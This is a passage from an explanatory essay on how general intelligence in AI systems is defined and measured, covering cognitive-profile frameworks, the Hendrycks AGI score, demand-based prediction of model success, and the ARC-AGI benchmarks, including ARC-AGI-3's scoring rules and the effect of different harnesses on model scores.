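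Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both claims can be true, since one is about unlimited resources and the other about actual ones. Chollet had also already said that human intelligence is highly specialised. His remaining disagreement with Goldfeder and colleagues is that they would not call it "general" or use people as the standard. Their goal is a system that can learn to exceed people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do.

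The chess example is weaker than it looks because it compares levels of skill. If intelligence is the ability to adapt, the relevant comparison is how much practice Carlsen and a chess program each needed to reach the same level. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure how fast a system learns new tasks, which they regard as a clear metric, but they don't settle what units to use. A program that plays a million practice games overnight learns faster than a person if speed is measured by time, but far more slowly if it is measured by the number of games. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave it to others to decide which tasks are useful enough to count.

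### Twenty hours or seventeen years

Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started a public argument about this in November 2026. According to NDTV (2026), an Anthropic mathematician had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, made in collaboration with Claude. Musk said this showed that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun answered that we still don't have "level-5" autonomous driving, meaning cars that can drive themselves anywhere a person could. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while the car companies have billions of hours of training data. One user replied that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training.

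Chollet's formula supports the user on one point. It includes both priors and experience, so the teenager's 20 hours alone aren't enough to measure intelligence. By 17, people know how objects move, what a child near a kerb might do, and often how to ride a bicycle. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues make a similar point in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. Someone who can drive one kind of vehicle learns to drive another more quickly, so learning time reflects existing knowledge as well as the ability to learn.

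Counting those years still leaves a large gap. At 16 waking hours a day, 17 years is about 99,000 hours. Even if every one of them helped with driving, one billion hours of data would be about 10,000 times as much. LeCun's conclusion holds if an hour provides about the same amount of information in both cases, but it may not. Much of the cars' data probably shows uneventful driving, and by Chollet's accounting, information a system has already absorbed doesn't add to its experience. The teenager also inherited some knowledge through evolution, which neither total includes. Chollet thinks this inheritance is fairly small, because natural selection passes information into genes very slowly.

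Chollet insists on a fixed level of skill, so the two drivers also have to reach the same standard. A teenager after 20 lessons is a beginner who might struggle on ice or in an unfamiliar city, while a Level 5 car must cope with both. Another user pointed out that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. A fairer comparison would measure how much relevant experience a car's software needed to drive as well as a new driver on the same roads, but LeCun's figures don't show this.

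Driving is a vivid example of learning efficiency but a poor test of it, because people already have so much relevant background. A game with invented rules and unfamiliar controls would be a less disputable test, because neither a person nor a machine could have practised it. Someone who had played hundreds of other games would still start with an advantage, and so would a model that had read about those games.

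## Replacing one score with a profile of abilities

An invented game can show how fast a system learns, but a fast learner might still misread people or fail to notice its own mistakes. Some researchers therefore want to test general intelligence one ability at a time and produce a cognitive profile, a set of scores showing where a system falls in the human range on each ability.

### Ten faculties on a human scale

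Google DeepMind's framework is the most detailed proposal of this kind. Burnell and colleagues drew its ten faculties from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting habitual responses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. They hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

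They propose measuring a system in three steps:

1. Testers give the system many tasks aimed at each faculty. They keep the tasks private, vary their format and difficulty, and have an independent third party audit both tasks and results.
2. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
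3. For each faculty, testers work out what percentage of those people the system outscores.

A system that outscores 340 of 500 people on the learning tasks would be at the 68th percentile for learning. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on one or more faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". They say a system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want to examine it further before drawing conclusions. Only about five of the 500 people would score above that level on each faculty.

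Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is a hard standard to meet. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, about one person in eleven would meet it. Most people therefore have a "significant" weakness by this standard, yet nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A system that scored above the median on every faculty would be unusually well-rounded, but a score slightly below the median on one faculty would be weak evidence against generality. A score near zero would be much stronger evidence, because few healthy adults would score that low on any faculty.

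### The missing tests

Burnell and colleagues drew profiles only for imaginary systems, and they don't think existing benchmarks are good enough to profile real ones. They found good tests for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are also public, so models may have trained on them.

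Their appendix shows how much a test of metacognition would have to cover:

| Part of metacognition | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of oneself | Knowing one's limitations, how one learns, what one has in memory, and how one tends to behave |
| Monitoring | Estimating the chance of being right, judging how well one has learned something, noticing errors, and knowing where a piece of information came from |
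| Control | Correcting errors, and choosing how to study or practise |

These abilities can come apart, as when Claude noticed its mistake in Flashback but kept making it.

The appendix also lists six kinds of learning that a system should be capable of: forming concepts, connecting things that occur together, learning from rewards and punishments, copying others, improving with practice, and picking up new languages. Burnell and colleagues count forgetting something as a failure of memory and never taking it in as a failure of learning. They add that a robust system should keep learning over time, whereas many current systems learn only during training or within a single prompt.

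To fill the gaps, DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle opened a contest for new tests in March 2026. It had five tracks, one for each of the four neglected faculties and one for executive functions, which Burnell and colleagues added. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall.

GAUGE was one of the four overall winners, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from Eros Innovation, which employs GAUGE's developers. GAUGE tests how accurately a model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when it is unsure. A model could judge its confidence accurately and still answer when unsure. The developers tested eight models on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge.

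An entrant in the executive functions track tested planning by asking models to schedule employees' shifts. A conventional program can calculate the best possible schedule, so each answer is marked against it from 0 to 100 instead of pass or fail. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), the entrant's account, reports that the models' average score fell from 81.5 on small problems to 28.6 on large ones. GPT-5.4 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 overall (71.4 to 63.1), but Claude scored higher on the large problems (47.6 to 31.2). A single planning score would therefore depend on the mix of problem sizes. Placing a model at a human percentile would also require people to do the same problems.

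A program can generate endless new scheduling problems, which makes memorising answers useless. But developers can also use the program to produce unlimited practice material, which Chollet wanted test designers to prevent.

An opinion piece, nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, reports that readers of the forum Hacker News accused another overall winner of submitting AI-generated work to the contest. The accusation is unconfirmed, and a test written with AI could still be sound, but researchers would need to audit the winning tests before using them in a profile.

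Google announced another test and another Kaggle contest in November. Kelly (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, describes the test as measuring language models' reliability across 544 prompts. Reliability should be measured separately because a system could outscore most people on average and still fail some simple questions.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) profiled the abilities of existing models five months before DeepMind published its framework. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. Its co-authors include Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

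Hendrycks and colleagues based their tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results by looking for groups of scores that rise and fall together. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory below it, and narrow ones such as remembering a short list of digits at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of the broad abilities and gave each 10 points, so a system with all ten abilities scores 100%.

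| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero on storing new information in long-term memory. The tasks include recalling an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the deficit to amnesia, because the model has to relearn the context in every interaction. Users can partly make up for it by putting a lot of text into the prompt, but the researchers say this is expensive and fails on tasks that build up context over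 days or weeks.

GPT-5 also scored zero on many smaller components, including avoiding made-up facts, worth 4 points, and adaptation, worth only 1. The researchers illustrate adaptation with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards without being told the rule and has to work it out from hearing only "right" or "wrong". These two components and long-term memory storage together make up 15 points, so a system could score 85% even if it made up facts, couldn't learn a hidden rule from feedback and retained nothing new.

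Twelve of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from tasks involving images or sound. GPT-4 could not perceive images, so its zero for visual processing reflects a missing input more than poor thinking. GPT-5 scored zero on the memory tasks even though it could read their text.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks for people to grade by hand. They accept that different graders may reach different totals and that other weights would be reasonable. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier proposals, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. The points measure whether a model can do the tasks, not what percentage of adults it would outscore, so GPT-5's total of 57% doesn't mean that it outperformed 57% of people or that it was 57% of the way to AGI in time or effort.

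The scores on the project page for *A Definition of AGI* are also old. In August 2026, the page still covered only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI had released several stronger models by then.

### When an average hides a missing ability

Imagine two systems tested on all ten of DeepMind's faculties. The first is at the 73rd percentile on every one. The second is at the 81st percentile on nine and at the 1st on learning. Their averages are the same:

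first system: (10 × 73) / 10 = 73

second system: (9 × 81 + 1) / 10 = 73

Scoring each system by its weakest ability separates them sharply. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is a compromise in which one very low score pulls the result down.

| Rule | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 73 | 73 |
| Geometric mean | 73 | 52 |
| Weakest ability | 73 | 1 |

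Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that an average can hide a serious weakness. They compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest components limit its power, and warn that a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would be "functionally impaired". They recommend publishing the profile of abilities along with the total score.

Scoring a system by its weakest ability would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, missing large gains in mathematics and reasoning. This rule is also sensitive to measurement error. If a system's true percentile is 73 on all ten faculties and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest of the ten estimates will be about 65 on average. Dividing the faculties into more parts would lower this figure further, because each extra estimate is another chance for a low result. The average score across abilities is therefore better for tracking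 progress, while the weakest ability is better for checking a claim that a system can match people at everything.

This also weakens the argument from the general factor. If every model scores zero on an ability, the scores for that ability don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. Researchers could therefore find a strong general factor in a set of models that all lacked long-term memory.

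### Matching abilities to a task's demands

How much a weakness matters depends on the task. Someone who asks a model to translate a paragraph may not care that it will forget the conversation tomorrow. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) account for this by rating what each test question demands and comparing those demands with the model's abilities.

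Researchers wrote 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands, each with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and recognising what one doesn't know. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two rate how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while she is away. Predicting where Sally will look when she returns might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

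OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people checked its ratings by rating a sample of the questions themselves and agreeing on a level for each. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs. Zhou and colleagues point out that no level is objectively correct, so they also judge the rubrics by how well the rubrics predict models' results.

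They then ran 15 language models on the questions. To estimate an ability, they select the questions on which it is the main demand and fit an S-shaped curve like the one behind Epoch's index:

P(correct) = σ(a × (ability − demand))

Here *a* sets how steep the curve is. The model's ability is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because the curve depends on the success rate at each level. The levels come from the rubrics, so adding a new model doesn't change the estimates for earlier ones, whereas adding one to Epoch's index can.

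To illustrate prediction, Zhou and colleagues describe a system with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question that demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the question demands level 4 of the second ability, where the system has only level 2, and its surplus in the third ability doesn't make up for that. Comparing averages would suggest success, since the system's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25.

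They trained a separate program for each model to estimate, from a question's demand ratings, the model's chance of answering correctly. On questions similar to the training questions, the programs distinguished successes from failures about as well as the best alternative methods, and their probabilities were considerably more accurate. On new tasks and new benchmarks, the programs predicted substantially better than the best alternative. This is good evidence that the ratings reflect some of the reasons models fail, at least on text questions with checkable answers.

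A Stanford University contest, AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, is testing such predictions more widely. Entrants submit code that predicts the probability that an AI system answered a question correctly, and the organisers run it on unreleased responses. They score entries by the average squared gap between that probability and the result. Submissions were due to close on 30 November 2026, with analysis to follow.

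### Human categories applied to machines

Psychologists developed their categories to describe differences between people, so the categories may not suit machines. The three proposals disagree, for example, about how to treat processing speed. Hendrycks and colleagues make it a tenth of their AGI score. Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Zhou and colleagues leave it out because they find it, like working memory, "not very insightful" for AI.

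A test result can also mean something different for a model than for a person. One of Hendrycks and colleagues' reading tasks is to fill in the missing letter in "do_r". An adult who can't do this probably has trouble reading. GPT-4 scored zero on this kind of task, yet it got full marks for writing and two of three points for reading comprehension. Language models receive text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, which makes spelling unexpectedly hard for them. GPT-4's zero therefore shows a real weakness, but not a general problem with reading.

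The structure of models' abilities may be unstable too. Zhou and colleagues note that studies of language models done months apart found different underlying factors as the set of models changed. Human populations change slowly enough for psychologists to use the same categories for decades.

Burnell and colleagues expect some human categories to be irrelevant to machines, and they note that AI systems have abilities people lack, such as generating images directly. They can still defend using a list of human abilities because they aim to find out whether machines match people, and the list can serve as a checklist for that even if machines work quite differently inside. For example, a system that can't learn a new skill most adults can learn falls short of human ability, whatever the cause.

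Diagnosing a model's weaknesses is harder. A low score for attention shows that attention is the problem only if the test isolates that faculty, and existing questions rarely isolate just one. In Zhou and colleagues' ratings, questions that demanded more learning and abstraction also tended to demand more metacognition and logical reasoning, so a model that fails such a question could be weak in any of them.

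### The whole system or the bare model

A profile also depends on what testers count as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would include its built-in tools. They argue that people will use the whole product, that developers often don't disclose how their systems work, and that the parts may be impossible to separate. They add that the human brain is also made up of parts with different functions.

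A tool can replace the ability that a test is meant to measure. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures searching instead of memory. Burnell and colleagues say that the people it is compared with should at least get the same tools. That makes the comparison fairer, but the test still measures searching. The researchers accept that testers will have to decide which tools to allow separately for each test.

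Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such help, saying that search tools and very long prompts can mask poor memory and create a "brittle illusion of general capability." Suppose an office assistant writes what it learns in a file and reads the file every morning. Burnell and colleagues would judge its memory by how well it keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism. Hendrycks and colleagues would ask whether the file still worked after weeks of accumulated notes. A long enough test could satisfy both. Testing the assistant with and without the file would also show how much the file helped. Judging by Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, such help can make a large difference.

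### From faculties to real tasks

Burnell and colleagues concede that "empirical work is still needed" to demonstrate how weaknesses in their ten faculties affect real work. They do give plausible reasons to expect a connection. A system that can't plan should struggle with tasks that have many steps, and one with poor social understanding should do badly in complex dealings with people.

Researchers could test the connection by giving the same agents both kinds of test. In OSWorld 2.0's purchasing task, some agents kept acting on an old budget after a message had changed it. A separate score for cognitive flexibility would be worth having if low scores predicted this error better than an overall average did. Otherwise, the profile would add little for that task.

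Zhou and colleagues showed that detailed ratings can predict success on individual questions, but during long tasks, information also changes and earlier mistakes affect later steps. Burnell and colleagues therefore consider it "absolutely critical" to test a system before deployment on the work it will actually do. They would use its cognitive profile to help explain any failures.

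## What the ARC-AGI results show about adapting to unfamiliar tasks

Burnell and colleagues found few tests of learning good enough to use in a cognitive profile. The ARC-AGI series is the longest-running attempt to build such a test. Chollet began it in 2019 to put his definition of intelligence into practice, and ARC Prize now runs it. Its makers look for tasks that ordinary people can do without training and AI systems can't. AI systems have caught up with each version so far. They may have learned to adapt as people do, or developers may have learned to prepare them for this kind of test.

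### Coloured grids

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 usually shows three pairs of grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. In one kind of puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains several scattered shapes and the second contains only the largest. The solver has to work out this rule and apply it to a new grid. Solvers get two attempts. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't help with the next.

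ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this format but used rules with more steps. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third version, reports that people take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second.

| Version | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (winner of the 2020 competition) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
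| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The early and later scores for the first two versions of ARC-AGI aren't strictly comparable, because competition entries run on a tight computing budget. The 2025 winner spent $0.20 per puzzle, while a system that ARC Prize verified at 54% on ARC-AGI-2 late that year cost about $30 per puzzle.

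Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow until 2024, when competitors began training their models further on each puzzle's examples during the test. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 achieved a high score that December, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) said that people would have to update all their intuitions about what AI could do. But ARC Prize later reported that OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in that model's training. This gave the model practice with the format, though it had not simply memorised the answers, because the tasks used for scoring were private.

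### A new form of overfitting

A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. ARC Prize kept its scoring puzzles private to prevent this, but *ARC Prize 2025* describes a form of overfitting that can happen anyway. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, a private puzzle may closely resemble one the model has already practised.

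There is strong evidence that the training data for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think included a lot of ARC-AGI material. ARC Prize gives models the grids as rows of numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or explaining which colour each number represents. Gemini still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses. ARC Prize could not measure how much the material helped or tell whether the exposure was deliberate.

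Small specialised models give clearer evidence that a high score doesn't require general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data, that solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Training and testing took little more than four hours on one chip. The model solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, so its skill was limited even on coloured-grid puzzles.

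CompressARC, a much smaller program, is evidence that some success comes from adaptation. It starts with random settings, trains only on the puzzle in front of it and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles. By Chollet's measure, this result could rank above a higher score from a model with years of relevant training, although the assumptions about grids that CompressARC's designers built in would count as prior knowledge.

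### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces puzzles with 135 simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use a few keys or click on a cell, depending on the game. The instructions to an AI system begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Players have to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

In the game cd82, the screen shows a container and a target picture. One key rotates the container and another pours paint. The player has to work out that the aim is to reproduce the picture in paint by lining up the container and dipping it. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 completed all six levels.

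GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports on ARC Prize's review of 160 replays by the two models. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out how to combine the two actions. Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 guessed that a game about key combinations might be Breakout, an arcade game with a paddle and bricks, and wasted moves as a result.

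The makers tried to prevent the overfitting they had seen before. They kept words, numbers and cultural symbols out of the games and checked that each game was different enough from the others. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. They also made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics.

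ARC Prize has publicly released only 25 games. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. Withholding these games protects the test but makes outside checks difficult. *Schema* (2026), a study of an agent that writes programs to model unfamiliar environments, could therefore use only the public games, which have 183 levels in total.

### Counting actions

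ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns by counting its actions, including those it spends exploring. The score for each completed level is:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², capped at 115%

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero. (The equation in the paper puts the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but the text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115%.)

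Later levels count for more because they combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones. With *n* levels and level scores s₁ to sₙ, the game score is:

game score = (1 × s₁ + 2 × s₂ + … + n × sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

A system that completes only the first four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficiently it plays. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

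Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for extra actions. A system that completes all six levels of a game but uses twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%. One that matches the baseline on the first three levels and fails the rest scores 6/21, or 29%, so it ranks higher despite completing only half the levels. ARC Prize defends squaring as a way to separate systems that understand a game from those that try everything. That is a reasonable goal, but the scores do not measure the percentage of games or levels a system can complete.

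*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the square also penalises exploration, which players can't avoid in a game without instructions. The human baseline partly accounts for this, because it comes from first-time players, who also had to explore.

The formula lowered the early models' scores, but to score below 1% they must also have failed most of the levels. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a system that completed every level as slowly as the rules allowed would still score about 4%.

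Under this rule, a system can reason for hours before each move, or simulate the game internally, without lowering its score. ARC Prize chose a single measure to make people and machines easy to compare, and Chollet's formula also leaves out computing power. The score therefore measures how much a system learns from each interaction, but gives little information about how much computation that learning takes.

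### Who counts as the typical human

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that for each game, at least two people completed every level, usually out of about ten who tried. Across the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another, bp35.

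The players were members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline, so one lucky run could set a very high standard. It then switched to the median of the players who completed each level and raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%.

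Someone who often gives up halfway through a game scores well below 100%, even if they are efficient on the levels they finish. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games can therefore make a low AI score look worse than it is. Most of the people tested would not have scored near 100%, so an AI score that high is more impressive than it looks.

### One harness and two games

Before the release, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tried them on the other public games. A harness from Duke University let the model write code to search its record of past moves. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On the game bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

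The tr87 and bp35 results are weak evidence for ARC Prize's conclusion that success with a specially built harness on games its designers have seen doesn't transfer to unseen ones. The researchers had worked with three other games, so the 97.1% score could itself be a case of successful transfer. The games also differ in difficulty. Half the people who tried tr87 solved it, compared with one in seven for bp35. The results show that a harness can help enormously in one game and not at all in another, but they don't separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty.

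ARC Prize also takes the 97.1% as evidence that models can perceive the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. A score on one game is too little evidence to rule this out for the others. If perception matters that much, low scores partly reflect poor perception, as some of the failures at Wordle did.

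### From 0.50% to 99.9%

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50% after ARC Prize rescored the results in April. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a specialised system had scored 12.58% in a preview competition the summer before, but that competition used only three hidden games, and the winner relied on an informed search for moves that changed the screen.

GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%, and in July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI objected that the test had handicapped Sol. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol could see that it had moved a block but not why. The harness also deleted the oldest part of long conversations, which held the model's first discoveries about the game.

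OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a new run that preserved the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol solved all six levels of cd82, where no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first. Its overall score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. News reports compared this with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Noqta notes that OpenAI had used the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones used for the official scores. The experiment is good evidence that the settings matter, but it doesn't show that Sol was better than Opus 5.

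ARC Prize tested Astra both ways in September. The Standard harness kept only Astra's notes, while the Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's reasoning and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize published results for several settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
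|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

The widely cited scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap is 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. More reasoning also made the runs cheaper, because Astra took fewer actions and so made fewer requests.

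When its reasoning was preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed it turning each game into a compact set of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track what was happening. Opus 4.7 had failed at one game, cd82, because it never formed such a model.

Astra was much less cost-efficient. The two headline runs cost about $475 and $342 per game, while the human players received roughly $13 to $16 per game, plus $5 for each success. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. In July, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and every run in the table cost more than that.

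OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%. It also revised some figures in its launch post, including one for a competitor. The Next Web reports that Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78%. These revisions don't cast doubt on the ARC-AGI-3 results, because ARC Prize ran those tests itself. Chollet gave Astra's Standard result as 66% in a post, but ARC Prize's published table lists 62.7%.

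### Preserved reasoning: ability or outside help?

People who took the test could remember why they had pressed a key, so a system that loses its reasoning after every move has a handicap they didn't have. Preserving that reasoning gives the model no information about the games, unlike a harness that contains a strategy for playing them. For both reasons, preserved reasoning counts as part of the system's own ability. DeepMind's researchers, who would test whole products, would presumably agree.

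Chollet accepts much of this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that are available to every customer and "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3". He admits that comparisons between companies are less equal when each uses its own settings, but finds this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

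The Standard score is also worth keeping because outsiders can read the notes that a model writes for itself, but they can't inspect the reasoning that the Provider Adapter harness preserves. A sceptic could add that a capable agent should know what to write down. Astra could take notes in the Standard harness and still did much worse there, so it must have left out things it later needed or recorded them badly.

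That weakness could matter in jobs where an agent has to hand over its work. But Astra seems to have struggled in the Standard harness mainly with carrying knowledge forward rather than acquiring it. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 98.4% at all four effort levels in the table, while without it the score varied from 38.6% to 62.7%.

The 99.9% score allows a fairer comparison with people, who also kept their memories, but the 62.7% score is a better measure of progress since March, when models also had only their own replies to rely on. Even the lower score is more than a hundred times the best score at release, so the improvement is large with either harness, although the choice of harness affects how close Astra came to the ceiling.

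### General adaptation or one family of games?

Astra's developers could not have trained it on the answers unless the semi-private games had leaked. ARC Prize considers the risk of a leak small, though it can't exclude one because it has to send the games to each company's servers. The games also have different rules from the public ones. Given this, the fact that Astra played them more efficiently than the median successful human is strong evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar game of this kind from very little interaction.

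Performance on these games is weaker evidence about other kinds of task. All the games use the same screen and small set of controls, and their levels get progressively harder. ARC Prize warns that developers could train on large numbers of similar games, as they may have done with the puzzles. It tries to discount scores that come from such preparation, but it can't inspect companies' training data. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so the company could have targeted the skills the benchmark tests.

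Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzles, called Witness, provides a partial check on the ARC-AGI-3 results. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on a particular genre of game.

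This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one person's test and concerns Opus 5, not Astra. Gains could also differ between puzzles because, for example, one test is harder or has more room for improvement. Researchers could learn more by giving Astra games with a new kind of screen, new controls and no levels, before any developer knew the format. If Astra still matched people the first time it played, training on one family of games would be a much less plausible explanation for its performance.

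Chollet's definition also takes account of practice before the test. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a system takes during the test, so even a score of 99.9% doesn't show that Astra, over its whole history, acquires skills as efficiently as a person.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that saturating it would not prove AGI. It maintained this position after Astra's result, citing the games' fixed rules and goals. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

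When ARC Prize published its data on human players, it presented the gap between people and machines as proof that AGI had not arrived. Astra has since closed that gap in one harness. Saying this doesn't prove that AGI has arrived can look like changing the standard after a system has met it, but a test can be better at refuting a claim than at confirming it. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill a human can acquire, so a system that can't learn simple games as people do fails it. Learning those games shows only a small part of that range.

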